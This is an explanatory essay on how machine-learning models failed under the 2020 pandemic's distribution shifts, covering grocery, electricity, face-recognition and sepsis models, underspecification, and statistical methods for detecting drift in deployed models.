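# What the model failures of 2020 suggest about advanced AI in unprecedented conditions

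## What broke in 2020, and why?

When the COVID-19 pandemic reached Europe and North America in the spring of 2020, people changed within days what they bought, when they used electricity and whether they wore masks. Companies and public bodies were relying on machine-learning models to predict purchases and electricity use and to recognise faces. Many of these models became much less accurate because they had learned from records of life before the pandemic. Engineers spent the following weeks and months repairing them, with mixed success.

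The episode matters for AI systems well beyond grocery forecasting because one abrupt change affected many working systems at once, while people were measuring the results. How far the lessons apply to more capable systems depends partly on how typical the change was, since it was both sudden and obvious. It also depends on whether models trained on far more varied data would handle such a change better than a model built for one job. Either way, the first step is an exact account of what went wrong in the ordinary cases.

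### Learning from the past

A predictive model is a function with many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. It takes an input $x$, say a product, a shop and an hour of the day, and returns a guess about an outcome $y$, say whether the product is on the shelf. Engineers gather past cases for which they know both $x$ and $y$, and a computer adjusts the parameters little by little until the guesses fit the recorded outcomes as closely as it can manage. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the goal as finding a function $f$ with a low value of

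$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right].$$

Here $P$ is the training distribution, meaning the pattern of inputs and outcomes that the past cases came from, $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong guess, and $R_P(f)$ is the average penalty. To check the result, engineers hold back a random sample of the cases from training and score the finished model on them. A good score supports a guarantee about the model's performance on future cases only if those cases also come from $P$.

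A *distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. One kind is *covariate shift*, in which the frequency of each input, $P(x)$, changes but the probability of each outcome given the input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Another is *concept drift*, in which $P(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same input now requires a different answer.

A shop that starts with 100 packs of toilet paper, sells 10 a day and gets no deliveries will have 70 left after three days. A model trained on many such weeks will treat "seen on the shelf three days ago" as strong evidence that the product is in stock. If customers start buying 60 packs a day, the 100 packs run out in less than two days, so the same input now calls for the opposite answer, which is called concept drift. If customers had only begun asking about toilet paper more often than about sun cream, while every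 product kept selling at its old pace, the change would have been a covariate shift, and the model's answer for each product would have stayed right.

The kind of shift a model faces depends partly on its inputs. If the shop's model is given the daily sales rate $r$ as well as the number of days $d$ since somebody saw the product, the true rule, "in stock if $r \times d < 100$", is the same before and after the panic buying. The panic is then a covariate shift, into sales rates that never occurred in training. But adding $r$ may not help much. If $r$ was close to 10 in all the past data, "in stock if $d < 10$" fits that data exactly as well as the true rule does, and nothing in the training favours one over the other.

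### Groceries, electricity and covered faces

Something very like the toilet-paper example happened at Instacart, an American company whose workers, called shoppers, collect groceries from ordinary stores for customers who order online. Instacart can't see the shelves directly, so it uses a model that, by its own account, estimates the probability that each item in its catalogue is in the store. When the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement. The model is trained on shoppers' reports of "found" and "not found".

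*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), published in *Fortune* that June, reports that the figure Instacart used to judge the model fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. Customers who used to buy toilet paper now and then were emptying the shelves of it, along with wipes, hand gel, eggs and cheese, so past records of which items shoppers had found no longer matched the stores. Vanian describes the figure as the "accuracy of a metric used to evaluate how many items are found" and gives no formula, though people usually quote it as the model's accuracy. If it partly counts how many of the ordered items shoppers found, some of the fall reflects emptier shelves as well as worse predictions. The direction and rough size of the decline are clear enough, but the exact 32-point drop is less reliable.

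Instacart's main fix was to train its model on less data, cutting the window from several weeks of reports to at most ten days. Ten days after an abrupt change, a four-week window still holds 18 days of data from before the change, so only 36% of its examples reflect the new conditions, while all of the examples in a ten-day window do. The shorter window also means a smaller sample and noisier estimates, which matters most for products that few people order. Sharath Rao, the company's machine-learning director, described the choice to Vanian as a trade-off between the volume of the data and its freshness.

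The engineers also retuned the model's settings and recalculated the probabilities more often. Vanian reported that the recalculation went from every three hours to every hour, whereas Instacart wrote that it had doubled the rate. By June the figure had climbed back to about 85%, recovering three quarters of the drop. It may have stopped there partly because conditions were still changing. In the week before the article appeared, the protests over the killing of George Floyd changed which stores were open and what they stocked. Instacart later conceded that the design of its model at the time struggled to keep pace with store inventories, and it eventually built a new one that makes predictions in real time.

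Vanian presents Instacart as one of many companies that were overhauling their models that spring. Press accounts like this one show how widespread the trouble was, but they are a poor way to measure it because the companies chose what to disclose. The data on French electricity are much better for that purpose.

Grid operators need to forecast demand because they can store very little power. Électricité de France, the country's main supplier, uses a *generalized additive model*, which adds up a separate smooth curve for each influence on demand: the temperature, the time of year, the day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020), a paper from the company's research division, trained such a model on data from 2012 to August 2019 and tested it on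 later data, including the lockdown. The model's average error was 1.39% from September to mid-March and 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, when its forecasts were nearly always too high.

The coefficients show what had drifted. The old model had learned how each day's demand follows from the previous day's, including the jump from a quiet Sunday to a busy Monday. With offices and shops closed, every day's pattern of demand came to resemble a Saturday's, and the jump shrank. When Obst and colleagues refitted the model on lockdown data, the coefficients linking each working day to the day before it dropped, Monday's most of all, while Saturday's rose because Fridays had become much quieter. The temperature curves hardly changed. The correct forecast for a Monday, given Sunday's demand, was therefore different, just as the correct answer for "seen three days ago" was in the shop.

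Their main remedy leaves the curves alone and puts an adjustable multiplier in front of each. If $f(x_t)$ is the list of curve values at time $t$ and $\theta_t$ the list of multipliers, the forecast is $\hat y_t=\theta_t^{\top} f(x_t)$. Once the true demand $y_t$ is in, an old algorithm called the *Kalman filter* moves the multipliers in proportion to the error:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+K_t\,(y_t-\hat y_t),\qquad K_t=\frac{P_t f(x_t)}{f(x_t)^{\top}P_t f(x_t)+\sigma^2}.$$

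How quickly the model adapts depends on the size of $P_t$, the uncertainty in the multipliers, relative to $\sigma^2$, the ordinary noise in demand. With a single multiplier and a curve value of 1, if $P_t$ is a hundredth of $\sigma^2$, the multiplier moves by about 1% of the latest error. A long stable history makes $P_t$ small, so the model changes slowly. If $P_t$ equals $\sigma^2$, the multiplier moves by half the error, and the model catches up with a new situation in a few days. The filter can add a little uncertainty at every step, which lets the multipliers drift. Obst and colleagues also tried adding a large amount once, at the date of the lockdown.

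They compared these variants with several others. One kept training the old model on the few days of French lockdown data available (*fine-tuning*), and another applied the correction that the same procedure had found in Italy, where the lockdown began a week earlier. The percentages below are the average errors that Obst and colleagues report.

| Forecasting method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
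|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no updating | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, multipliers assumed constant | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Kalman filter, multipliers free to drift | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter, drift plus a break on the lockdown date | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuned on French lockdown data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Correction from Italy only | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Weighted mixture of twelve forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

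By the second period, the best single methods were close to their normal error. Automatic updating alone cut the first month's error from 4.83% to 3.66%, and marking the date of the break cut it further to 2.73%. So a little under half of the improvement came from information a person supplied, though in 2020 that date was widely reported. Obst and colleagues also worked in hindsight. They set the break at 16 March, a day before the lockdown officially began, because behaviour had already changed. They also gave the models observed temperatures, where a working forecaster would have had only weather forecasts. The comparison between methods is fair, but the absolute errors are probably a little lower than they would have been in live use.

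Over the first two days of lockdown, when there was almost no French data to learn from, the Italian correction had a typical error (root mean square) of 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the standard model. Over the second period it did worse than no correction at all, because Italian demand recovered sooner than French. The mixture keeps shifting weight towards forecasts that have recently done well, so it could use the Italian correction early and drop it later. It also benefited from a deliberately crude forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. That forecast was bad on its own, with an error of 6.09% in the first month, but it helped because it was too low while all the others were too high.

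Face recognition failed in another way. Masks changed the image without changing the correct answer, since a traveller in a mask is still the person in the passport photograph. This is close to a pure covariate shift, though a severe one, because masks hid much of the useful information.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, runs an ongoing test of commercial and academic face-recognition software. An algorithm gets two photographs and returns a similarity score, and a score above a threshold counts as a match. NIST sets the threshold so that at most one impostor in 100,000 gets through, then measures the share of same-person pairs that are rejected, called the *false non-match rate*. In July 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported results for 89 algorithms that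 developers had submitted before the pandemic, without masks in mind. The researchers used software to draw masks onto border-crossing photographs and compared them with unmasked photographs from immigration applications, in a set of 6.2 million images.

Every algorithm did worse on masked faces. The best ones rejected about 5% of genuine travellers wearing the largest mask, which hid some 70% of the face, up from about 0.3% without a mask. For the median algorithm, a mask covering the nose to the usual height multiplied failures by about 25. Some algorithms that had failed on fewer than 1% of bare faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. Travellers usually try again when a gate does not open, but that might not help when the cause is the mask rather than a bad angle.

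A follow-up in November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. Their median failure rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than that of the older algorithms, a modest gain, but some developers improved far more. An algorithm that the French company Idemia submitted in October 2019 rejected 64.7% of genuine travellers in a wide, light-blue mask of normal height, while its July 2020 successor rejected 5.4%. The gains probably came from adapting the algorithms to masks, but that is an inference, because NIST did not know how developers had changed their algorithms or whether any given one was designed with masks in mind.

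After the repair, even the leading algorithms still rejected 2.4% to 5% of masked travellers, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% of bare-faced ones. Ngan and colleagues equated this with the best results on uncovered faces in mid-2017, so masks set accuracy back by roughly three years. Some newer algorithms that did well on bare faces still failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones. When both photographs showed a mask, most algorithms accepted impostors 10 to 100 times as often as before at the same threshold. Wrong acceptances are also harder to catch than wrong rejections, because no annoyed passenger comes to the desk to report them.

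All these figures are for masks drawn digitally in plain colours. They may not hold for real masks, which crease, slip and change how a camera sets its exposure.

### A hospital model that held

Some models kept working. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (Epifano, Glass and colleagues, 2023) describes two small neural networks that used twelve first-day measurements, such as blood lactate, age and kidney function, to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die. One was an ordinary network, and the other was a Bayesian network, which attaches an estimate of its own uncertainty to each prediction. Both were trained on nearly 200,000 records from two public databases. The team put them into use in January 2021, during a COVID-19 surge, and did not retrain them afterwards.

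The share of patients who died rose from 8% in the training data to about 80% among the 2021 patients whose outcomes the team recorded. Yet measured performance improved. The share of correct predictions rose from 77% to 90% for the ordinary network and to 95% for the Bayesian one. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, rose from 0.87 to 0.99. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor.

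Epifano and colleagues put this down partly to how they had trained the networks. When only 8% of patients die, a network can score well by predicting survival for nearly everybody. To prevent that, they weighted errors on patients who died almost fifteen times as heavily in one network, and discarded most of the survivors' records when training the other. Both networks therefore treated death and survival as about equally likely beforehand, which made them less accurate in ordinary times. Predicting that everyone survives would have been right 92% of the time in the training data, well above the networks' 77%. But the training had also removed the assumption that most patients survive, which stopped being true in the pandemic. In 2021, predicting that everyone survives would have been right 20% of the time.

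That accounts for why the networks did not collapse. It does not account for the rise, as a short calculation shows. On the training data the Bayesian network caught 80% of the deaths and correctly cleared 79% of the survivors. If both rates had stayed the same in 2021, with four deaths for every survivor, its accuracy would have been

$$0.8\times 0.80+0.2\times 0.79\approx 0.80,$$

a gain of one to three points over the old figure, where the measured gain was eighteen. The AUC is stranger still, because it does not depend on how common death is, so rebalancing cannot have raised it.

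Two more ordinary explanations fit better. The first is chance. The team recorded outcomes for only 21 of the 59 patients in the 2021 group, and the 95% accuracy comes from 20 correct predictions. A network that is right 80% of the time would do at least that well in about 6% of groups this size. The AUC of 0.99 is based on about four survivors. The second explanation is that these patients were easier to judge. The doctors recorded their own predictions before looking at the networks', and were right for 95% of the 2021 group and 83% of the 22 patients in 2023, matching the Bayesian network's accuracy in each group. Busy clinicians had to type twelve numbers into a phone for each patient, and nobody knows which patients they skipped.

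So the networks probably did hold up, for a reason their makers can identify, and the improvement is most likely an accident of a small and odd sample. This is a useful warning about the other examples too, because accuracy can rise or fall a lot when the mix of cases changes, even if the model is no better or worse at telling them apart.

### Why the tests gave no warning

Before the pandemic all these systems had passed their tests, but a better score did not guarantee that a system would cope better with masks. In late 2019 two Chinese companies, Deepglint and Dahua, each submitted an algorithm to NIST. On bare faces the two were nearly tied, with false non-match rates of 0.39% for Deepglint's and 0.38% for Dahua's. On faces in the wide light-blue mask, Ngan and colleagues measured 2.4% for Deepglint's and 17.8% for Dahua's, a gap that the earlier scores gave no sign of. Deepglint's was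 the best of all the algorithms they tested on that mask, including those submitted after the pandemic had begun, and Dahua's came forty-first.

D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The shop's two rules, "in stock if $d<10$" and "in stock if $r\times d<100$", are a small example. They agree on every past observation but disagree as soon as sales speed up. Because they score the same, which one the training procedure returns depends on something irrelevant, such as the random numbers the computer starts with.

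The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In the standard textbook model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, and only that difference can be estimated from the early data. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, which doubles infections every three and a half days, so the two curves are indistinguishable through the first weeks. But 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated data from the model itself, so that they only had to recover $\beta$ and $D$, and still got forecasts whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of $D$ at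 which the computer started its search.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same with real data. Using British genetic records, they built 1,000 versions of a score that predicts pressure inside the eye, differing only in which of several near-duplicate genetic markers each version used. The versions performed about equally well on held-out British patients. On patients of other backgrounds, performance varied widely, and a version's results on the British group barely predicted its results there (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They also trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random starting numbers. All 50 scored within a fraction of a percentage point of 75.9%, but the team reports substantial differences in how well such copies perform when the images change.

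They distinguish underspecification from a second kind of failure, which they call structural. In a structural failure, the training data conflict with the task, so any model that fits the past well must fail in use. Such models tend to err in the same way, whereas underspecified models err in different ways. By that measure, the failure of the French forecasts in mid-March was mostly structural. All the models trained only on earlier years overestimated demand, and choosing a different model that fit those years equally well would not have predicted the office closures. The Instacart failure seems structural too, although there is only one model to judge from.

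The mask failures look much more like underspecification. The training photographs already included eyes and foreheads, and a model could rely on them more or less heavily without changing its score on bare faces. Deepglint and Dahua surely differed in their data and designs too, whereas D'Amour and colleagues held those fixed, so the comparison is not a clean demonstration. That hardly matters for someone choosing software in 2019, because two products with the same test result differed more than sevenfold under a condition the test left out.

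The two kinds of failure call for different precautions. Modellers can do little in advance about the structural kind except prepare to update quickly, as the Kalman filter does. For underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which score a model on deliberately altered inputs. They note that epidemic modellers who advise governments already do something similar, and also use outside evidence on contacts and the course of the illness to constrain $\beta$ and $D$. NIST's mask study was a stress test in this sense. NIST had used the study's photographs as a benchmark since 2018, and surgical and smog masks were common in parts of the world long before that, so in principle it could have run the study in 2019. But it would have needed a reason to choose masks over all the other things that might one day cover a face.

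## Would a slow or hidden shift be noticed?

NIST tested face recognition algorithms on masked faces in 2020 because everyone could see that people had started wearing masks. Most of that year's repairs similarly depended on engineers knowing when conditions had changed and why. It also helped that the errors were large, the correct answers often arrived within hours or days, and staff were already looking for trouble. Without these advantages, a shift could go unnoticed for years.

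Bennett, Balusu and colleagues (2022), in *The Silent Problem*, expect most drift to be slower and less obvious than it was in March 2020. They are probably right, but they give no count, and counting would be hard because nobody records a shift they don't notice. The history of one widely used model that failed in both obvious and hidden ways is more informative.

### The sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

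In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses complained that the sepsis model was producing too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the alerts as spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make this a case of concept drift.

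Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case. The table gives daily figures for the 24 hospitals combined, with shares calculated from the paper's counts.

| Week, counted from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
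|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Even with a known date, the change took weeks to show. The number of alerts barely moved at first, because the hospitals were emptying while the remaining patients were getting sicker. The share of patients with an alert rose sooner. It had stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% for the eight weeks before the first case, and reached 10.6% one week after it. Somebody plotting that share could perhaps have spotted the change a week or more before Michigan acted, though the figure for a single hospital would have been noisier.

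Knowing the cause did not settle whether the model was wrong, either. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and they point out that cancelled operations and sicker patients could explain the higher share of patients with alerts. Cancelled operations alone cannot explain it. If everyone who left between the first and fifth rows of the table had been a patient without an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14.4%, but the actual share was 20.5%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker, or ill in a different way. The model may have been right to flag many of them, since more than a quarter of the people hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care. The case for concept drift therefore rests mainly on the judgment of clinicians, including the chair of the committee that switched the model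 off, who co-wrote the letter. They may well be right, but it is still not clear how much of the model's behaviour was an error, even though this was one of the most visible failures of the year and happened in a hospital full of experts.

Epic's sepsis model was already failing quietly before the pandemic. A University of Michigan team later tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health-policy institute (IHPI), gives the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, as 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and chance would give 0.5. The model sent alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in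 predictive power*, an article on a health-technology news site. These figures imply that about 7% of all patients had sepsis, so an alert raised a patient's chance of having it from roughly 7% to 12%.

Epic disputed the study, and part of the gap comes from different definitions of a correct answer. Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and set its start at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, told the institute that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

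Other hospitals found much the same. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model, covering 922,754 cases, and reports an AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between the results reflects real differences between hospitals rather than chance, so one hospital's result is a poor guide to how the model will perform at another.

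The nurses in 2020 noticed the problem because the extra alerts interrupted their work. A missed case of sepsis is harder to notice, since a doctor eventually makes the diagnosis or the patient deteriorates for what looks like an ordinary reason. Staff who are looking for problems will therefore find some kinds much sooner than others. The model's low accuracy was discovered only because researchers checked old records and compared every score with what happened to the patient.

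Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same set of about 227,000 hospital visits across four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, yet more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. With the new version, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different alert system without knowing it.

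### How long detection takes

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with the outcomes as they come in. How soon this reveals a problem depends on the number of outcomes, the size of the decline and the *label delay*, which is the time between a prediction and the moment its correctness can be known. If a model is right with probability $p$, its measured accuracy over $n$ outcomes varies by chance with a standard error of

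$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 outcomes a day and a normal accuracy of 93%, the standard error of a day's figure is 0.8 percentage points. A fall to 61%, like the one at Instacart, is about 40 standard errors and would be obvious after the first 20 outcomes.

Now suppose the model makes 50 predictions a day, loses half a percentage point of accuracy each month, and has its outcomes reported 90 days late. A 30-day average covers 1,500 outcomes and has a standard error of 0.66 points, so an alarm set at two standard errors requires a drop of 1.3 points. Because the average includes predictions from earlier in the month, when the model was more accurate, it takes a little over three months of decline to fall that far. With the three-month reporting delay, the alarm goes off a little over six months after the decline begins.

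By then the model has made about 9,200 predictions, and about 140 of them were wrong because of the drift. The sudden fall would have caused 320 extra errors on its first day. A slow shift does its damage more gradually, which is more reassuring for a grocer than for a hospital. Two standard errors is also a loose threshold. With one check a month, it gives about a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold to three standard errors cuts that to under 2%, but detection then takes about seven and a half months.

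Real drift can be much slower than half a point a month. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained networks on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 at a Boston hospital and tested them on patients admitted up to 2019. No single event separates the periods. The largest drop in AUC was 0.090, for sepsis in 2017–2019, or about 0.01 a year. For 100 newly admitted patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, this drop meant one more missed case than in the early years, which no nurse or doctor would notice from experience.

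Guo and colleagues also tried several training methods meant to make models less sensitive to such changes by finding patterns that stay the same from one period to the next. Overall, these did no better than ordinary training on the same records. Adding records up to 2016 helped, but for some tasks the updated models still did worse than ones trained on data from 2017–2019. A hospital that can't prevent the drift has to either detect it or retrain its models on a schedule.

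The causes of a shift can be ordinary. Finlayson and colleagues call the 2020 sepsis case an extreme example and list many milder ones. A laboratory may adopt a more sensitive blood test, so a detectable level of the same protein no longer means what it did. A software update may change the definition of a variable. Insurers may start paying differently for sepsis, so doctors record more of it. None of these changes makes the news, and the person who could explain one may work in a billing office and not know that the model exists.

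### Watching without outcomes

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that in many settings the outcomes are late, expensive or missing. The outcomes that are available can also mislead. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues warn about hospitals that check a small fixed sample of cases. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the mix of patients. They will measure an accuracy of about 91%. If the mix of patients reverses, the true accuracy falls to about 81%, but the monthly check still gives 91%.

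An alternative is to compare the inputs and ignore the outcomes. A common method starts by turning each case $x$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$ that summarises it. It then averages the lists for $n$ old cases and for $m$ new ones, and measures how far apart the averages are:

$$D=\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varphi(x'_j)\right\rVert^2.$$

With a suitable $\varphi$, $D$ estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. To test whether $D$ is larger than chance would produce, the computer mixes the old and new cases, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates $D$, repeating the whole process perhaps a thousand times. If almost none of the shuffled values is as large as the original, the inputs have probably changed.

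The same comparison works on the model's outputs. Wong's count of sepsis alerts is a simple example, because the share of patients with an alert can be tracked without knowing who has sepsis. Engineers can also track the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, since a drop may be a sign of unfamiliar cases. Confidence is a weak guide if it rests on patterns that no longer hold. For example, the shop's model would have been very confident that toilet paper seen three days earlier was still in stock.

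That example illustrates a general blind spot. Pure concept drift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, and the model computes its outputs and confidence from the inputs alone, so their distributions stay the same too. No test that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish the period before the drift from the period after it, however much data it has. In practice, a change in the world usually affects the inputs as well, and monitors that work without outcomes rely on this.

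### COVID-19 in an X-ray archive

Kore and colleagues used the pandemic to test these methods on a real shift. They had 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Ontario, and a neural network that predicts 14 findings such as pneumonia. They tracked the network's AUC over time. They also ran a test that compared its inputs (the images, each reduced to 512 numbers) and outputs (the 14 predictions) together.

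The change was obvious to the radiologists, but the AUC stayed nearly flat through the first wave. The combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, but with a delay. Part of the delay came from the test's design, which compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them. When patients stayed away in early 2020, the researchers had to extend the periods to find enough images.

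The AUC may have correctly shown that the network was still performing the task it was trained for. Its 14 findings did not include COVID-19, but an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient can still show an ordinary lung opacity that the network recognises. The AUC couldn't show that doctors now needed to know whether a patient had COVID-19, which the network had not been trained to detect. The labels used as correct answers came from software that processes radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues caution that a shift could affect such labels too.

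The researchers then created artificial shifts by adding extra patients from one group at a time. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%, and nobody knows why. Detection also depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers added men, 4,000 images were enough to detect a 40% increase, but 500 were not enough to detect any increase they tried. Collecting 4,000 chest X-rays takes a large radiology department days and a small one months.

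Overall scores again hid most of the change in performance. When Kore and colleagues changed the balance between hospital sites, the average scores across all 14 findings moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more. Tracking each finding separately is more sensitive, but the results are noisy and someone has to review every graph.

### False alarms

A monitor can also be too sensitive. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built a neat demonstration with two public chest X-ray networks. Each network turns an image into a list $h$ of 1,024 numbers and obtains its outputs as weighted sums, $z=Wh+b$. If a change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta=0$, then

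$$W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b,$$

and the outputs stay exactly as they were. Of the 1,024 independent directions in which $h$ can move, 1,013 have no effect on any output. The team shifted $h$ along such directions in six trials. A monitor that watched the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six, and a monitor that watched the outputs raised none.

The team also altered the images in 30 ways, such as by blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the changes and the output monitor for 52%. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of how much worse the networks' probabilities became, while the internal signals did no better than guessing the average harm. However, one of the internal signals best predicted the loss in AUC, so outputs are not always the right thing to watch. Both networks had also fallen short of the team's own minimum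 accuracy on these images, so the results are about what the alarms mean rather than about safety in a clinic.

Much of the recent work tries to make monitors respond only to harmful shifts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as a series of bets. Once the outcome of each new case is known, the monitor calculates the fraction $p$ of earlier errors that were larger than the new one. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that $p$ will be small, meaning that errors have grown. One of the bets multiplies the money by $1.5-p$, which averages 1 if nothing has changed, so the gambler can't expect to gain without a shift. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches a chosen level $c$, and the chance that this *ever* happens without a shift is at most $1/c$.

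With this guarantee, the chance of a false alarm doesn't keep growing the longer somebody looks, as it does with the monthly checks. But the guarantee delays detection, and a stricter limit on false alarms adds far more delay when the failure is slight than when it is dramatic. If every new error is larger than 95% of the old ones, each bet multiplies the money by 1.45, and reaching a threshold of 100 takes 13 cases. Allowing only one false alarm in a thousand instead of one in a hundred raises the threshold to 1,000, which takes six more cases. For a subtle shift that lowers the average $p$ from 0.5 to 0.45, the same gambler needs roughly 600 cases to reach 100 and about 900 to reach 1,000.

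WATCH is also designed to ignore harmless changes. If patients become somewhat younger, it gives more weight to earlier errors on young patients, so that it compares similar patients. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If the main monitor raises an alarm while the inputs look normal, the cause is probably concept drift, such as a new strain of infection that is unusually severe in children. If the new patients are far older than any in the earlier data, WATCH has no comparable errors to reweight, so it raises an alarm. Prinster and colleagues report better results than existing methods on real data. But the main monitor needs the true outcome for each patient, so if outcomes take 90 days to arrive, its evidence of a shift is delayed by 90 days too.

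Other methods try to reduce the need for true outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that combines a small number of true outcomes with many machine-generated ones. It raises an alarm only when the model's average error rises too far above its normal level, and it limits the chance of a false alarm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that uses no new outcomes. Like related methods, it looks for disagreement between models that fit the past equally well, like the shop's two rules for toilet paper. When such models start to give different answers, at least one of them must be wrong. The paper includes a proof that, under its assumptions, harmless shifts will rarely set off the alarm.

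Watching for disagreement among models makes sense when the problem is underspecification. It would have been much less useful for French electricity demand forecasts in March 2020, when the models all erred in the same direction.

### Assistants and agents

All these methods assume that each prediction has a correct answer, even if it arrives late. Much of the work people now give to general AI systems has no such answer. An assistant may draft a contract or suggest a treatment. An *agent*, which is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, may reorganise a company's files. A flaw in the contract might surface in a lawsuit three years later, or it might never surface.

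Companies can collect substitute measures, such as users' ratings or whether a program passes its automatic tests. But ratings share a weakness with Epic's evaluation of its sepsis model, which partly measured the model against what clinicians had already recognised. Ratings depend on what users recognise, so a confident wrong answer on a subject the user doesn't know may well get a good rating. If the system's mistakes become harder to spot as conditions change, the ratings could rise.

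Comparing new inputs with earlier ones is difficult because people's requests change every day. A new film or tax form would shift them, so a sensitive monitor would raise alarms constantly. A less sensitive one might miss a small group of users whose questions now have different answers. Output monitors can catch crude changes, such as an agent suddenly deleting far more files than before, but no single probability shows whether a written answer is right.

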